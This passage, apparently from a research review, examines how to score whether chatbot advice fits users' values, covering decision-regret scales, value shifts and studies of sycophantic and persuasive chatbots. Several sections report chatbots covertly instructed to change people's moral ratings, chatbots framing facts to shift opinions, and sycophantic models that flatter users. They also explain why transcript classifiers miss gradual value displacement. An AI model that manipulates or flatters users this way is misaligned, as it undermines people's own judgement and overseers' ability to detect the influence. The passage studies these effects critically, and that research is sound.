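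Measuring regret only reveals bad advice if the advice leads to results that people notice and dislike. It would not detect an adviser who persuaded people to accept something they did not originally want but could comfortably live with. It could also favour an adviser who steered everyone away from risk. For example, a patient who avoids surgery has no surgical complications to regret, and she may never find out how much further she could have walked with surgery.

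Regret also reflects how people made the decision, not only how it turned out. In *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer*, men who felt more rushed when they chose a treatment had more regret later. They answered the question about feeling rushed before they knew how the treatment would turn out, so a bad result can't have affected their memory of the choice. Among the Chinese patients, too, regret correlated more strongly with how little effort staff had made to involve them (0.33) than with poor physical health (0.17).

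Evidence from decision aids is harder to interpret. Naye and colleagues report that the more rigorous trials in Cochrane's review found less regret among people who used an aid. But *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of studies of young women with cancer deciding whether to preserve their fertility, describes three trials in which early results did not clearly favour the aids. About a month after the women enrolled, average regret scores ranged from 14.2 to 24.4 with an aid and from 13.9 to 19.7 without one. One possible reason is that an aid makes the rejected option more vivid, and a woman who understands what she gave up may regret it more than one who never considered it.

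### When to ask

The PhenX Toolkit recommends measuring regret once a person can reflect on the effects of the decision. It advises against using the scale for an ongoing process such as a treatment plan, because the person has no single decision to look back on. Many conversations with chatbots have the same problem. A user who asks about her career every few weeks for a year may not know which decision the scale refers to.

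Even for a single decision, no date is clearly the right one to measure regret. The user who moved for the job might score 60 after a month, when she is lonely and living out of boxes, and 10 after a year, when she has friends and likes her work. The later score seems more relevant to how her life went. But it may be lower both because her life improved and because she had a year to get used to her choice.

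Her regret may have fallen because she adapted. She may have found that she can manage with fewer visits to her parents, which she could not have known when she decided. It may also have fallen through self-justification, because she can't easily get the old job back and it is more comfortable to believe that moving was right all along. The DRS would record the same fall in either case. How much people regret a choice can also depend on whether they can reverse it and whether they ever learn how the alternative would have gone.

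Small changes in one person's score may not reflect a change in regret. The German caregivers answered the scale again after a median of 12 weeks, and the ICC was 0.71. The researchers calculated that an individual's score has to change by about 30 points before we can be confident that the change is more than measurement error. If the hill walker's score fell 25 points over a year, from 55 to 30, we could not tell whether she regretted her operation any less.

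Group averages are more stable, but participants drop out of long follow-ups. *Longitudinal regret and information satisfaction after deciding* surveyed 382 Dutch men with prostate cancer soon after they chose a treatment, then measured their regret six and twelve months later. At twelve months, 43 men regretted their choice, or 15% of those who answered, which implies that only about 290 men were still answering. If the unhappiest men were the most likely to stop, the true rate of regret was higher than 15%.

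A researcher could avoid most of the influence of luck by asking about regret before the result is known. The trial by van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues measured regret before treatment as well as 6 and 12 months afterwards. An early score is a useful baseline, because a later rise must come from something that happened after the decision. On its own, though, it mostly reflects how confident a person feels, so it has the same problems as the DCS.

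Asking people about regret can affect them. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of breast cancer surgery in which regret was difficult to assess and the questions affected a patient. Someone who has accepted an irreversible operation may not wonder whether it was wise until a researcher asks her.

### Regret about using AI

Two studies from 2025 measured regret about relying on AI, one with the Decision Regret Scale (DRS) and one with a single question. In both, people regretted using AI more than using human advisers. Neither study followed people through a real decision about their own lives or looked for regret in real conversations with chatbots.

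Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis. Each person read one version of the story, in which the new employee either used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or asked a senior analyst. The story also described which of the two the employee's colleagues or manager usually relied on. In every version, the client complained that the analysis was not good enough. Participants then filled in the DRS as if they were the employee.

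The researchers reported average answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The results below are converted to the usual scale from 0 to 100 and combine the versions about colleagues and managers.

| The employee used | Others at the firm usually used | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Senior analyst | 83 |
| AI tool | AI tool | 73 |
| Senior analyst | AI tool | 56 |
| Senior analyst | Senior analyst | 55 |

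After adjustment for age, sex, education and the other features of the story, using AI added about 22 points to regret. Going against what others did added about 6 points. AI use still increased regret when it was normal at the firm, but by less.

The bottom row of the table also tests the hill walker's case. A new employee who asks a senior analyst for help, as everyone else does, has chosen sensibly. The average regret score was still 55, far above what most medical studies find. Nobody read a version in which the client was pleased, so we can't say how much of this regret was due to the complaint, but it is hard to see what else these participants had to regret.

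The experiment cannot show whether using AI fitted anyone's values. The choice was written into the story, so participants did not decide anything, and nobody asked them what they cared about. Their comments suggest a different explanation for the gap. Participants put less blame on technology than on people. If the senior analyst gives poor advice, the employee can share the blame with someone who should have known better. An employee who relied on ChatGPT has to take more of the blame, and so regrets the choice more.

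In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) asked 87 participants, recruited through a US university, to choose which columns of an unfamiliar dataset to use in a report on sales. Four of the five groups could ask for up to ten suggestions, drawn from the same list of seven relevant and three irrelevant columns. The researchers told one group that the suggestions came from an AI model, another that they came from a human expert and a third that they came from a group of analysts. The fourth group saw suggestions with no source, and the fifth received no suggestions.

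Afterwards, participants rated how much they regretted relying on the guidance, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot).

| Stated source of the guidance | Median regret | Median reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Human expert | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Group of analysts | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No source given | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The advice was equally good in all four groups, so its quality cannot explain the differences in regret. Participants who thought it came from AI also rated it at least as highly as the others did for giving valuable suggestions. The group with no stated source had a median regret of 3.5, between the AI group and the human groups, which suggests that the AI label may have increased regret while the human labels reduced it.

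The study was small, with 17 or 18 people in each group, and its preregistered hypotheses did not include regret. People in the AI group also reported relying on the guidance somewhat more than those who thought it came from humans, so they had more reliance to regret. After adjusting for how people rated the guidance, regret was still 1.46 points higher when the guidance was attributed to AI than when it was attributed to a group of analysts (p = 0.02). After adjusting instead for changes in people's opinions of the guidance, the difference was 1.06 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

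Narechania and colleagues suggest that people may feel uneasy about getting help from a machine, even when the help is good. Participants had also learned that their boss would examine their work, so some may have worried about having to defend it. Both explanations concern the source of the advice and have little to do with whether a choice fitted the person's values.

Some of this regret may be reasonable. In the first experiment, several participants thought the senior analyst would have produced a better report, and a new employee who ignored an experienced colleague might well be right to think so. Participants in the second study could likewise have believed an expert would have given them better suggestions, since they did not know the lists were identical. That would be regret about which adviser they used, and would be weak evidence of whether they were right to follow the advice.

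Suppose the user with the job offer would get the same advice from a careers counsellor as from a chatbot, and that she follows it and the job goes badly. If the results of the first experiment applied to her decision, she would score about 22 points higher on the DRS after taking the chatbot's advice than after taking the counsellor's. A researcher who relied on regret would conclude that the chatbot gave worse advice. Comparing two chatbots would avoid much of this problem, because she would know in both cases that the advice came from a machine.

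The researcher would also have to adapt the form, which asks about a decision made after talking to a health professional. The terms on the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page allow users to add the name of a decision but not to make other changes. The five statements seem to transfer well enough, since alpha was 0.89 in the experiment about the consulting firm. But alpha only measures how consistently people answered the statements, and their answers could be just as consistent if all five reflected whom they blamed.

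## When the advice changes the values it is scored against

A concordance score depends less on luck than a regret score does, but it relies on people's stated values, which advice can change. An adviser could therefore raise the score without improving the choice. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether chatbots shift people's values, but they used moral questions, a political question and other people's dilemmas, not decisions in the participants' own lives.

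### Do people have fixed values to report?

The way a researcher asks about preferences can change the answer. Many people would rather play a bet with a good chance of a small prize than one with a small chance of a large prize. But when they have to price each bet, they often price the second one higher. In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic present such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. In an article of the same name, Slovic says the reversals raise difficult questions about the nature of human values. If two equally reasonable methods rank a person's options in opposite orders, it is unclear which ranking is really hers.

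The usual reply is that careful questioning still finds stable priorities. In the arthritis study, for example, patients' ratings of pain relief and avoiding surgery were fairly stable over a month. But this doesn't show that the patients had fixed values stored away, because a person who works out her answer afresh each time will probably reach the same one if the question and her circumstances haven't changed.

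The disagreement is partly about what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences*, a review article, argues that preferences are always constructed if the word just means sensitive to context. A researcher scoring advice can leave that debate open and ask whether a user would have given different ratings after talking to a different adviser.

### One move, two scores

Suppose the user with the job offer has three concerns about moving house. She rates how important each one is before and after she talks to a chatbot.

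| Concern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing less of her parents | 9 | 4 |
| Leaving her friends | 7 | 3 |
| The disruption of moving | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |

She takes the job and moves. All three concerns count against moving, so her dissonance score is 7 on her baseline values (the ones she stated before any advice) and 3 on her later ones. The same choice looks like a poor fit on the first score and a fairly good one on the second.

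At least two conversations could have produced these numbers. In one, the chatbot asks what she would miss in an ordinary week. She realises that she rated her parents at 9 because she thought a good daughter should, and that she finds living so close to them rather stifling. This conversation clarified her values, because her later ratings describe what she cares about better than her earlier ones did. In the other, the chatbot keeps returning to her career and treats each worry as nerves, until she starts to feel childish for having mentioned her parents at all. This conversation displaced her values in favour of the chatbot's priorities.

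The researcher can't solve this by always using the baseline ratings. The user may not have had considered preferences until she talked the decision through, so the baseline would penalise an adviser that helped her think. But using her later ratings would reward any adviser that could talk her out of her concerns, including one whose developer had trained it to lower dissonance scores.

*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes a similar problem with systems that recommend films. If a viewer only moderately enjoys a recommendation, the system can make its predictions more accurate in two ways. It can update its prediction of what she likes, or it can keep showing her the same type of film until she likes it more, since people tend to grow fonder of things they see repeatedly.

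#### Values made during the decision

There may also have been nothing definite to clarify. Villiger discusses choices in which neither option is better, but the options differ too much for the person to be indifferent. His example is choosing between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that a person in this position can create a new reason for choosing an option by committing to it. The person choosing a career might decide that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being.

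Villiger thinks a chatbot can help with this, either by prompting her to think of a reason herself or by offering one that she recognises as good and adopts. He argues that an adopted reason is still her own, but that she would not be acting on her own reason if she simply did what the chatbot told her. So the user with the job offer might have lowered her ratings because she decided, during the conversation, to become someone who puts her work first for a while, which would be neither clarification nor displacement.

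This seems right in principle, since people also adopt reasons from friends and books. But Villiger assumes a rational person and an AI system without biases, so we can't infer from his argument how often real users consider a chatbot's reasons before adopting them. Someone who adopted a reason after careful thought and someone who merely gave in could both change their ratings from 7 to 3.

### An experiment with a neutral chatbot

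A chatbot may shift people's values even when its developer has told it not to take sides. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a comparison group.

Participants went through three phases in one session. In each phase they read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice to that person, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In one dilemma, which was close to the job example, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. The other two were about family and leaving home. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas.

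Only the second phase involved AI. Before writing their advice, people in the three chatbot groups discussed the dilemma with the chatbot for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed it to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any values or recommend an option. The comparison group saw the same screen but couldn't reply. They read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

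#### How they measured values

The questionnaire was the PVQ-RR, which has 57 short descriptions of people. Participants rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The PVQ-RR measures broad values, whereas a dissonance score uses concerns about one decision.

Rahman and colleagues divided the questionnaire into three sets of 19 descriptions so that nobody saw the same one twice. They first checked with 100 other people that the three sets gave similar results. They then grouped most of the answers into four kinds of value:

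- openness to change, such as independence and new experiences
- self-enhancement, such as success and influence
- conservation, such as security and tradition
- self-transcendence, such as caring for others

To measure priorities, they subtracted each person's average rating from his or her scores, so that someone who rated everything highly would not seem to care more about everything. They then calculated:

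personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

A score above zero means a person gives more weight to personal values than to social ones. All four groups started with average scores below zero, between −0.29 and −0.47.

#### What they found

Right after the conversation, all three chatbot groups had shifted more towards personal values than the comparison group had. The effect size in the table is this extra shift divided by the standard deviation of first-phase scores.

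| Chatbot | Extra shift towards personal values | Effect size | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.020 |

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. People rated success and influence as more like them than before, but their raw ratings for caring about others hardly changed.

The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the third phase, which took people about six minutes. The chatbot groups then differed from the comparison group by between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group also moving towards personal values. The chatbot groups had not fully returned to their starting point, but overall they had moved no further than people who never had a conversation.

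A shift that lasts a few minutes can still matter if the person decides during those minutes. If the user with the job offer accepts it during the chat, she will probably still move, even if her parents seem more important to her again by dinner. A researcher who asks about her values right after the chat would record the temporary ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, measuring them again later, or collecting them separately from it.

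We can't tell from the experiment whether the shift changed anyone's decision, because participants advised strangers and the researchers did not score which option they recommended. Participants' advice did contain more words and ideas from their own chatbot than from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so they were using what they had read.

The cause of the shift is also unclear. The chatbot groups spent nearly four minutes longer on the second phase, so extra time to think may have contributed. The chatbots could also raise new considerations, while the fixed text only repeated those in the dilemma.

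### Telling clarification from displacement

#### Does the change last?

If the user now understands herself better, she should still give the new ratings two weeks later. A change that disappears within minutes, like the one in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, is more likely to reflect what the conversation had brought to mind.

But a lasting change can also be displacement. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, most of them young adults, to rate how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. One was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed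 four other scenarios with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Avoided moral questions (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes were still there after two weeks, although the chatbot had chosen its side only to oppose the person's view. It is hard to see this as helping people discover their own values.

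Some of the change may have come from the study's design, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. People rated particular acts, so the study is better evidence of changed judgements than of changed values.

Villiger notes that some experiences change what people value, as when new parents come to prefer evenings at home to parties. If the user who moved rates her concerns at 3 after a year in the new city, the rating may reflect her life there. To measure the conversation's effect, the researcher should ask her again a few days after it, but before she accepts the job.

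#### Does she endorse it once she knows how it happened?

The researcher could show her the transcript and point out that the chatbot brought up her career in nine of its ten replies. If she says she hadn't noticed and wants to change her rating for her parents back to 8, the conversation probably displaced her values. If she says she needed someone to keep asking about her career, that is some evidence that the conversation helped her.

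She has to know how the change came about, because how much she likes an adviser is a poor guide to its influence. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, people found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

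This test is limited because she judges the conversation by the values it left her with. If the chatbot has persuaded her that ambition matters more than family, she may approve of that change. Her approval is therefore weaker evidence than her rejection would be.

#### Does it follow from new facts?

Suppose the chatbot tells her that a new train line will bring her parents within 40 minutes, and her rating for seeing less of them falls from 9 to 4. She may care about them as much as before, because many people would express a smaller loss as a lower rating. The researcher can test whether the fact alone explains the drop by giving it to similar users in a leaflet. If their ratings fall as much, the conversation added little beyond the fact.

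People's preferences can also change when the facts stay the same. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned Americans to one of three chatbots and asked them before and after the conversation whether the government should spend more or less on defence. All three chatbots used the same accurate information about the budget. One framed it in favour of cuts, for example by stressing what the money could do for schools and health care. Another framed it in favour of an increase, and the third was neutral. Compared with the neutral group, people who talked to the first chatbot ended up wanting lower spending, and people who talked to the second wanted higher spending.

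The analysis covered 336 of the 514 people recruited. The rest had connection problems, sent too few messages or did not finish the survey. If people who disliked a chatbot's arguments were more likely to stop early, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

This test can be wrong in both directions. The user who realised that she had rated her parents out of duty learned no new fact about the job, yet the conversation helped her. A chatbot can also mislead her with facts alone, if it tells her about the train line but leaves out her father's failing health.

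#### Do different advisers push people in different directions?

A researcher could randomly assign similar users to two chatbots and compare their later ratings. If both chatbots only helped people discover values they already had, the two groups should end up with similar averages. If the average rating for concerns about moving falls to 3 in one group and rises to 8 in the other, at least one chatbot is doing something else. Unlike the other tests, this one doesn't depend on users' ability to explain why they changed their minds, but it can't show what happened to any one user because it only compares groups.

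The defence experiment is an example, since people's preferences depended on which chatbot they got. An adviser might also leave the average rating unchanged because it persuaded half its users and pushed the other half in the opposite direction. In the experiment, about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase, and some people became more committed to their original view.

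ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal values, even though they come from three different companies. Rahman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models share a slant, since other studies have found that these models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations. But discussing a dilemma with anyone may make people think more about success. A comparison group that talked to a person for the same length of time would help distinguish these explanations.

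### Looking for displaced values in real conversations

Researchers have also looked for displacement in ordinary chatbot use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation distorts her value judgements if it moves her away from judgements that reflect her own values. But the researchers could not see users' values in a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, this potential arises when the user relies on the AI to make moral judgements for her or to tell her what her own values are.

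The researchers used AI models to do the classification:

1. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for each kind of potential distortion.
3. For conversations rated moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
4. Models then grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

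The ratings for value judgements have four levels.

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps her authority |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong |
| Severe | The user systematically hands her moral judgements over to the AI |

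Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for value-judgement distortion. In typical cases, users repeatedly asked the AI whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted its verdict. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

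#### Regret and disavowal as evidence

To find cases of actual distortion, Sharma and colleagues looked for users who later expressed regret or resentment, for example by writing that they should have trusted their gut. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message the AI drafted, and then wrote "it wasn't me".

The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn that this does not prove none occurred. A user may never notice the change, or may notice it later and not go back to tell the chatbot. The model apparently identified some cases in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, since the researchers report ratings for actual value-judgement distortion there. Users gave those conversations fewer positive ratings than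 average, but gave more positive ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval at the time is therefore not a reliable sign that the user's values are intact.

Disavowal is much better evidence of displacement than regret is. If the user who moved writes "I wish I'd never come, the rent has doubled", she may only be unhappy with how things turned out. If she writes "you had me believing that my family didn't matter", she is rejecting the value judgement, though she may also be miserable in the new city and want someone to blame.

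#### The limits of classifying transcripts

A model that reads a transcript has a record of how the user and the chatbot talked, but not of what the user valued beforehand. Someone can ask a chatbot for a moral verdict and get one that matches her values exactly, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is not always harmful. A chatbot can also shift a user's values even when she makes every judgement herself. The conversations in Rahman and colleagues' experiment would probably be rated "none" or "mild", because the chatbot offered considerations and left the decision to the user, yet people's stated values changed. A low rate of potential distortion therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot rarely changes what people say they value.

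The analysis also treated each conversation separately. If the user with the job offer discussed it on ten evenings and became slightly less concerned about her parents each time, the model might detect nothing unusual in any one transcript.

The classifier makes mistakes too. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases. The screening step also lost about 10% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on any of the scales.

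Errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 1 in 2,000 conversations is severe, and the model wrongly rates 1 in 2,000 of the others as severe. Even if it caught every severe case, about half of its severe ratings would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

Finally, one version of Claude judged conversations with Claude. If both models treat the same kind of advice as balanced, the judge may miss the adviser's slant. Comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings helps, but a person reading the transcript doesn't know what the user valued beforehand either, unless someone asked her before the chat.

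## What studies of AI advice have measured

Experimenters can ask people what they value before they talk to a chatbot, which someone reading transcripts can't do. But the main experiments on AI advice from 2025 and 2026 mostly measured whether people followed the advice, felt better, changed their minds or made fewer mistakes. Two research teams also recorded participants' values or goals, but neither used them to score participants' choices. One of the experiments took place in a hospital.

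### Following the advice

Many people say they do what a chatbot suggests. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly represented the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers tested eight versions of the adviser, which differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, asked for specific actions, or included information about the user. A ninth group talked to the chatbot about hobbies.

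Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The gap is also hard to interpret because advice about a hobby is different from advice about a problem. Nobody in the experiment consulted a person, so it didn't test whether people follow chatbots more readily than friends.

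Suppose the user with the job offer had taken part, and GPT-4o had suggested spending a weekend in the new city. If she went, she would count as having followed the advice. She would also count if GPT-4o had suggested resigning the next morning and she did, regardless of what she had said about her parents.

Giving the chatbot information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think this information probably made the advice more feasible and useful. If so, the information may also have made people's choices fit their values better. But a chatbot can make its advice sound tailored, for example by mentioning the user's parents, while recommending the same thing to everyone.

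Participants rated how valuable the advice was to them. Once the analysis included how strongly people intended to follow the advice, these ratings did not help predict who followed it. In an exploratory analysis, people whom the chatbot had flattered more were more likely to follow its advice.

People may also follow advice without thinking much about the reasons for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments on everyday dilemmas between selfish and generous actions. In one, a chatbot backed its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. In another, people who had just seen the chatbot give poor, rambling advice were no less persuaded by its next recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude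 that users defer to the chatbot one answer at a time, as long as the answer seems good enough. So even when a study finds that people usually follow AI advice, many of them may never have compared it with anything they care about.

### Feeling better and feeling understood

Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being, with a single score combining ten questionnaires about mood, anxiety, sleep, work and similar topics. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice had improved more than those who did not. This was equally true of the hobby group, so it may only mean that people who act on suggestions were already more ready to change something in their lives.

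Every group talked to a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether AI advice is better than no advice. Two or three weeks is also a short time to judge a career decision. Someone who confronts her brother about their father's care might sleep badly for two weeks and still have done what mattered most to her.

#### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults for a three-week experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to a group without AI. The sycophantic version affirmed users' views, the challenging version questioned them, and the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides.

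People in the AI groups had 12 conversations, each about a personal topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do the most harm there.

The sycophantic chatbot did well on the measures a company might collect from its customers. Compared with the neutral group, its users felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to act on the advice. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They spent about as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group).

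In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other styles to say it gave the most useful advice.

These outcomes do not show whether the advice suited the users. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of others. That might be a fault if the user cares deeply about her friends, but less of one if she always puts herself last.

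Sycophancy is also a problem for the simple match. If the user with the job offer says she is leaning towards taking it, a sycophantic chatbot will tell her she is right, and she will probably take it. Her choice then matches the preference she first stated, so the chatbot looks like a good adviser. A dissonance score might reveal that the choice conflicts with something else she values. She rated living near her parents at 10, and if that is the only consideration against moving, her score is 10, the worst possible.

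### Changing one's mind

Some researchers have studied decisions that people were still making. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 and asked each for two options they were torn between. About 37% of the decisions were about education, 26% about careers and 17% about moving.

Participants uploaded a photograph and a voice recording, and described their hopes for work, family, money and life in general. The researchers used these to make talking avatars that represented each participant 30 years older, after choosing one of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the avatars' memories and their side of the conversation. One group met a future self who had chosen option A, another met one who had chosen option B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both, plus a future self who had chosen option C, a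 new option the system had invented. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, C might be a professorship in bioengineering. The control group thought the decision over without meeting an avatar.

| Future selves the person met | Change in choice | With avatars | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
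| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The first two differences are weak evidence of persuasion. In the first row, seven of 38 people moved to A, compared with three of 37 in the control group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.068, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.31. The difference in the third row is harder to attribute to chance. The fourth comparison is somewhat unfair because people in the control group had to think of a third option themselves.

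The researchers gave the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) before and after. Conflict fell significantly only among people who met the self who had chosen B, from 3.68 to 3.52. If answers ran from 1 to 5, that is a drop of about 4 points on the usual 0-to-100 scale. The change in conflict did not differ significantly between groups. So the avatars seem to have affected what some people chose more than how torn they felt, and a researcher who used only the DCS would have missed the effect on choices.

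Participants who changed their choice did not necessarily make a better one. Those who met both avatars might have changed their minds because they finally understood what they wanted, or because the second avatar was more charming. The researchers designed each avatar to describe the best realistic version of its path, so participants who met only one heard a one-sided case for it. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

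The experiment came close to testing concordance. Participants described their hopes before meeting the avatars, and the system used those descriptions to invent option C. The researchers could have asked participants to rate their goals at the same point and compared the ratings with the final choices. A high concordance score for option C would need careful interpretation, though, because the system built that option from participants' own answers.

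### The right option for the wrong reason

Concordance scores compare a user's values with the option she chose, so they don't measure whether the adviser's reasons mattered to her. For example, an adviser could recommend a job that suits her but give the reason that it would impress people, when she cares about being able to pay for her parents' care.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, varied the recommendation and the reasons separately. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first completed the PVQ-21, a shorter questionnaire related to the one used to measure values in the experiment with the neutral chatbots. They then read eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party (caring for others) or prepare for a presentation (achievement).

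For every dilemma, the researchers wrote four replies with the help of AI models, so that each value supported each option. One reply could recommend going to the party because it shows you care about your friend, and another because it will strengthen your reputation. A third could recommend staying at home because you care for a friend best when you don't exhaust yourself. Human readers checked that each reply clearly expressed the intended option and value.

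Participants saw three of the four replies, each presented as coming from a different adviser, and chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own.

| Recommended the option that the person's values favoured | Argued from the value the person ranked higher | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 29% |

The most popular adviser shared people's values but recommended the option those values didn't favour. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view that still starts from what they care about. Among advisers who recommended the option the person's values favoured, sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference to popularity (31% and 29%). The study didn't include an adviser who differed from the person in both values and recommendation, so we can't tell how much shared reasons matter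 when the recommendation goes against a person's values.

A further difficulty is that the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire rather than from what participants said they would do. If a participant scored higher on caring for others than on achievement, the researchers assumed that her values favoured going to the party. But she might think that a good friend would forgive her for missing one birthday, in which case the adviser classified as disagreeing with her actually agreed.

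In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people described their own situations, and the sycophantic chatbot agreed with what they had just said. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the advisers agreed or disagreed with a view inferred from participants' broad values, about a dilemma that someone else had written. This difference may help to explain why Park and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the popularity of the sycophantic chatbot. To find out whether people like being contradicted, researchers would have to ask for their opinions before giving them advice.

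The preference also changed with the adviser's job. When participants considered new tasks, such as answering an angry public comment or screening job applicants, and could refuse all three advisers, they no longer favored the one that had recommended the other option. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they only wanted to consult an adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Someone can therefore like an adviser's reasoning without wanting to hand over the decision.

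### Advice before a real appointment

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. They randomly chose half of the people who booked appointments online and offered them a medical chatbot to use before the visit. They analysed 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which it was offered.

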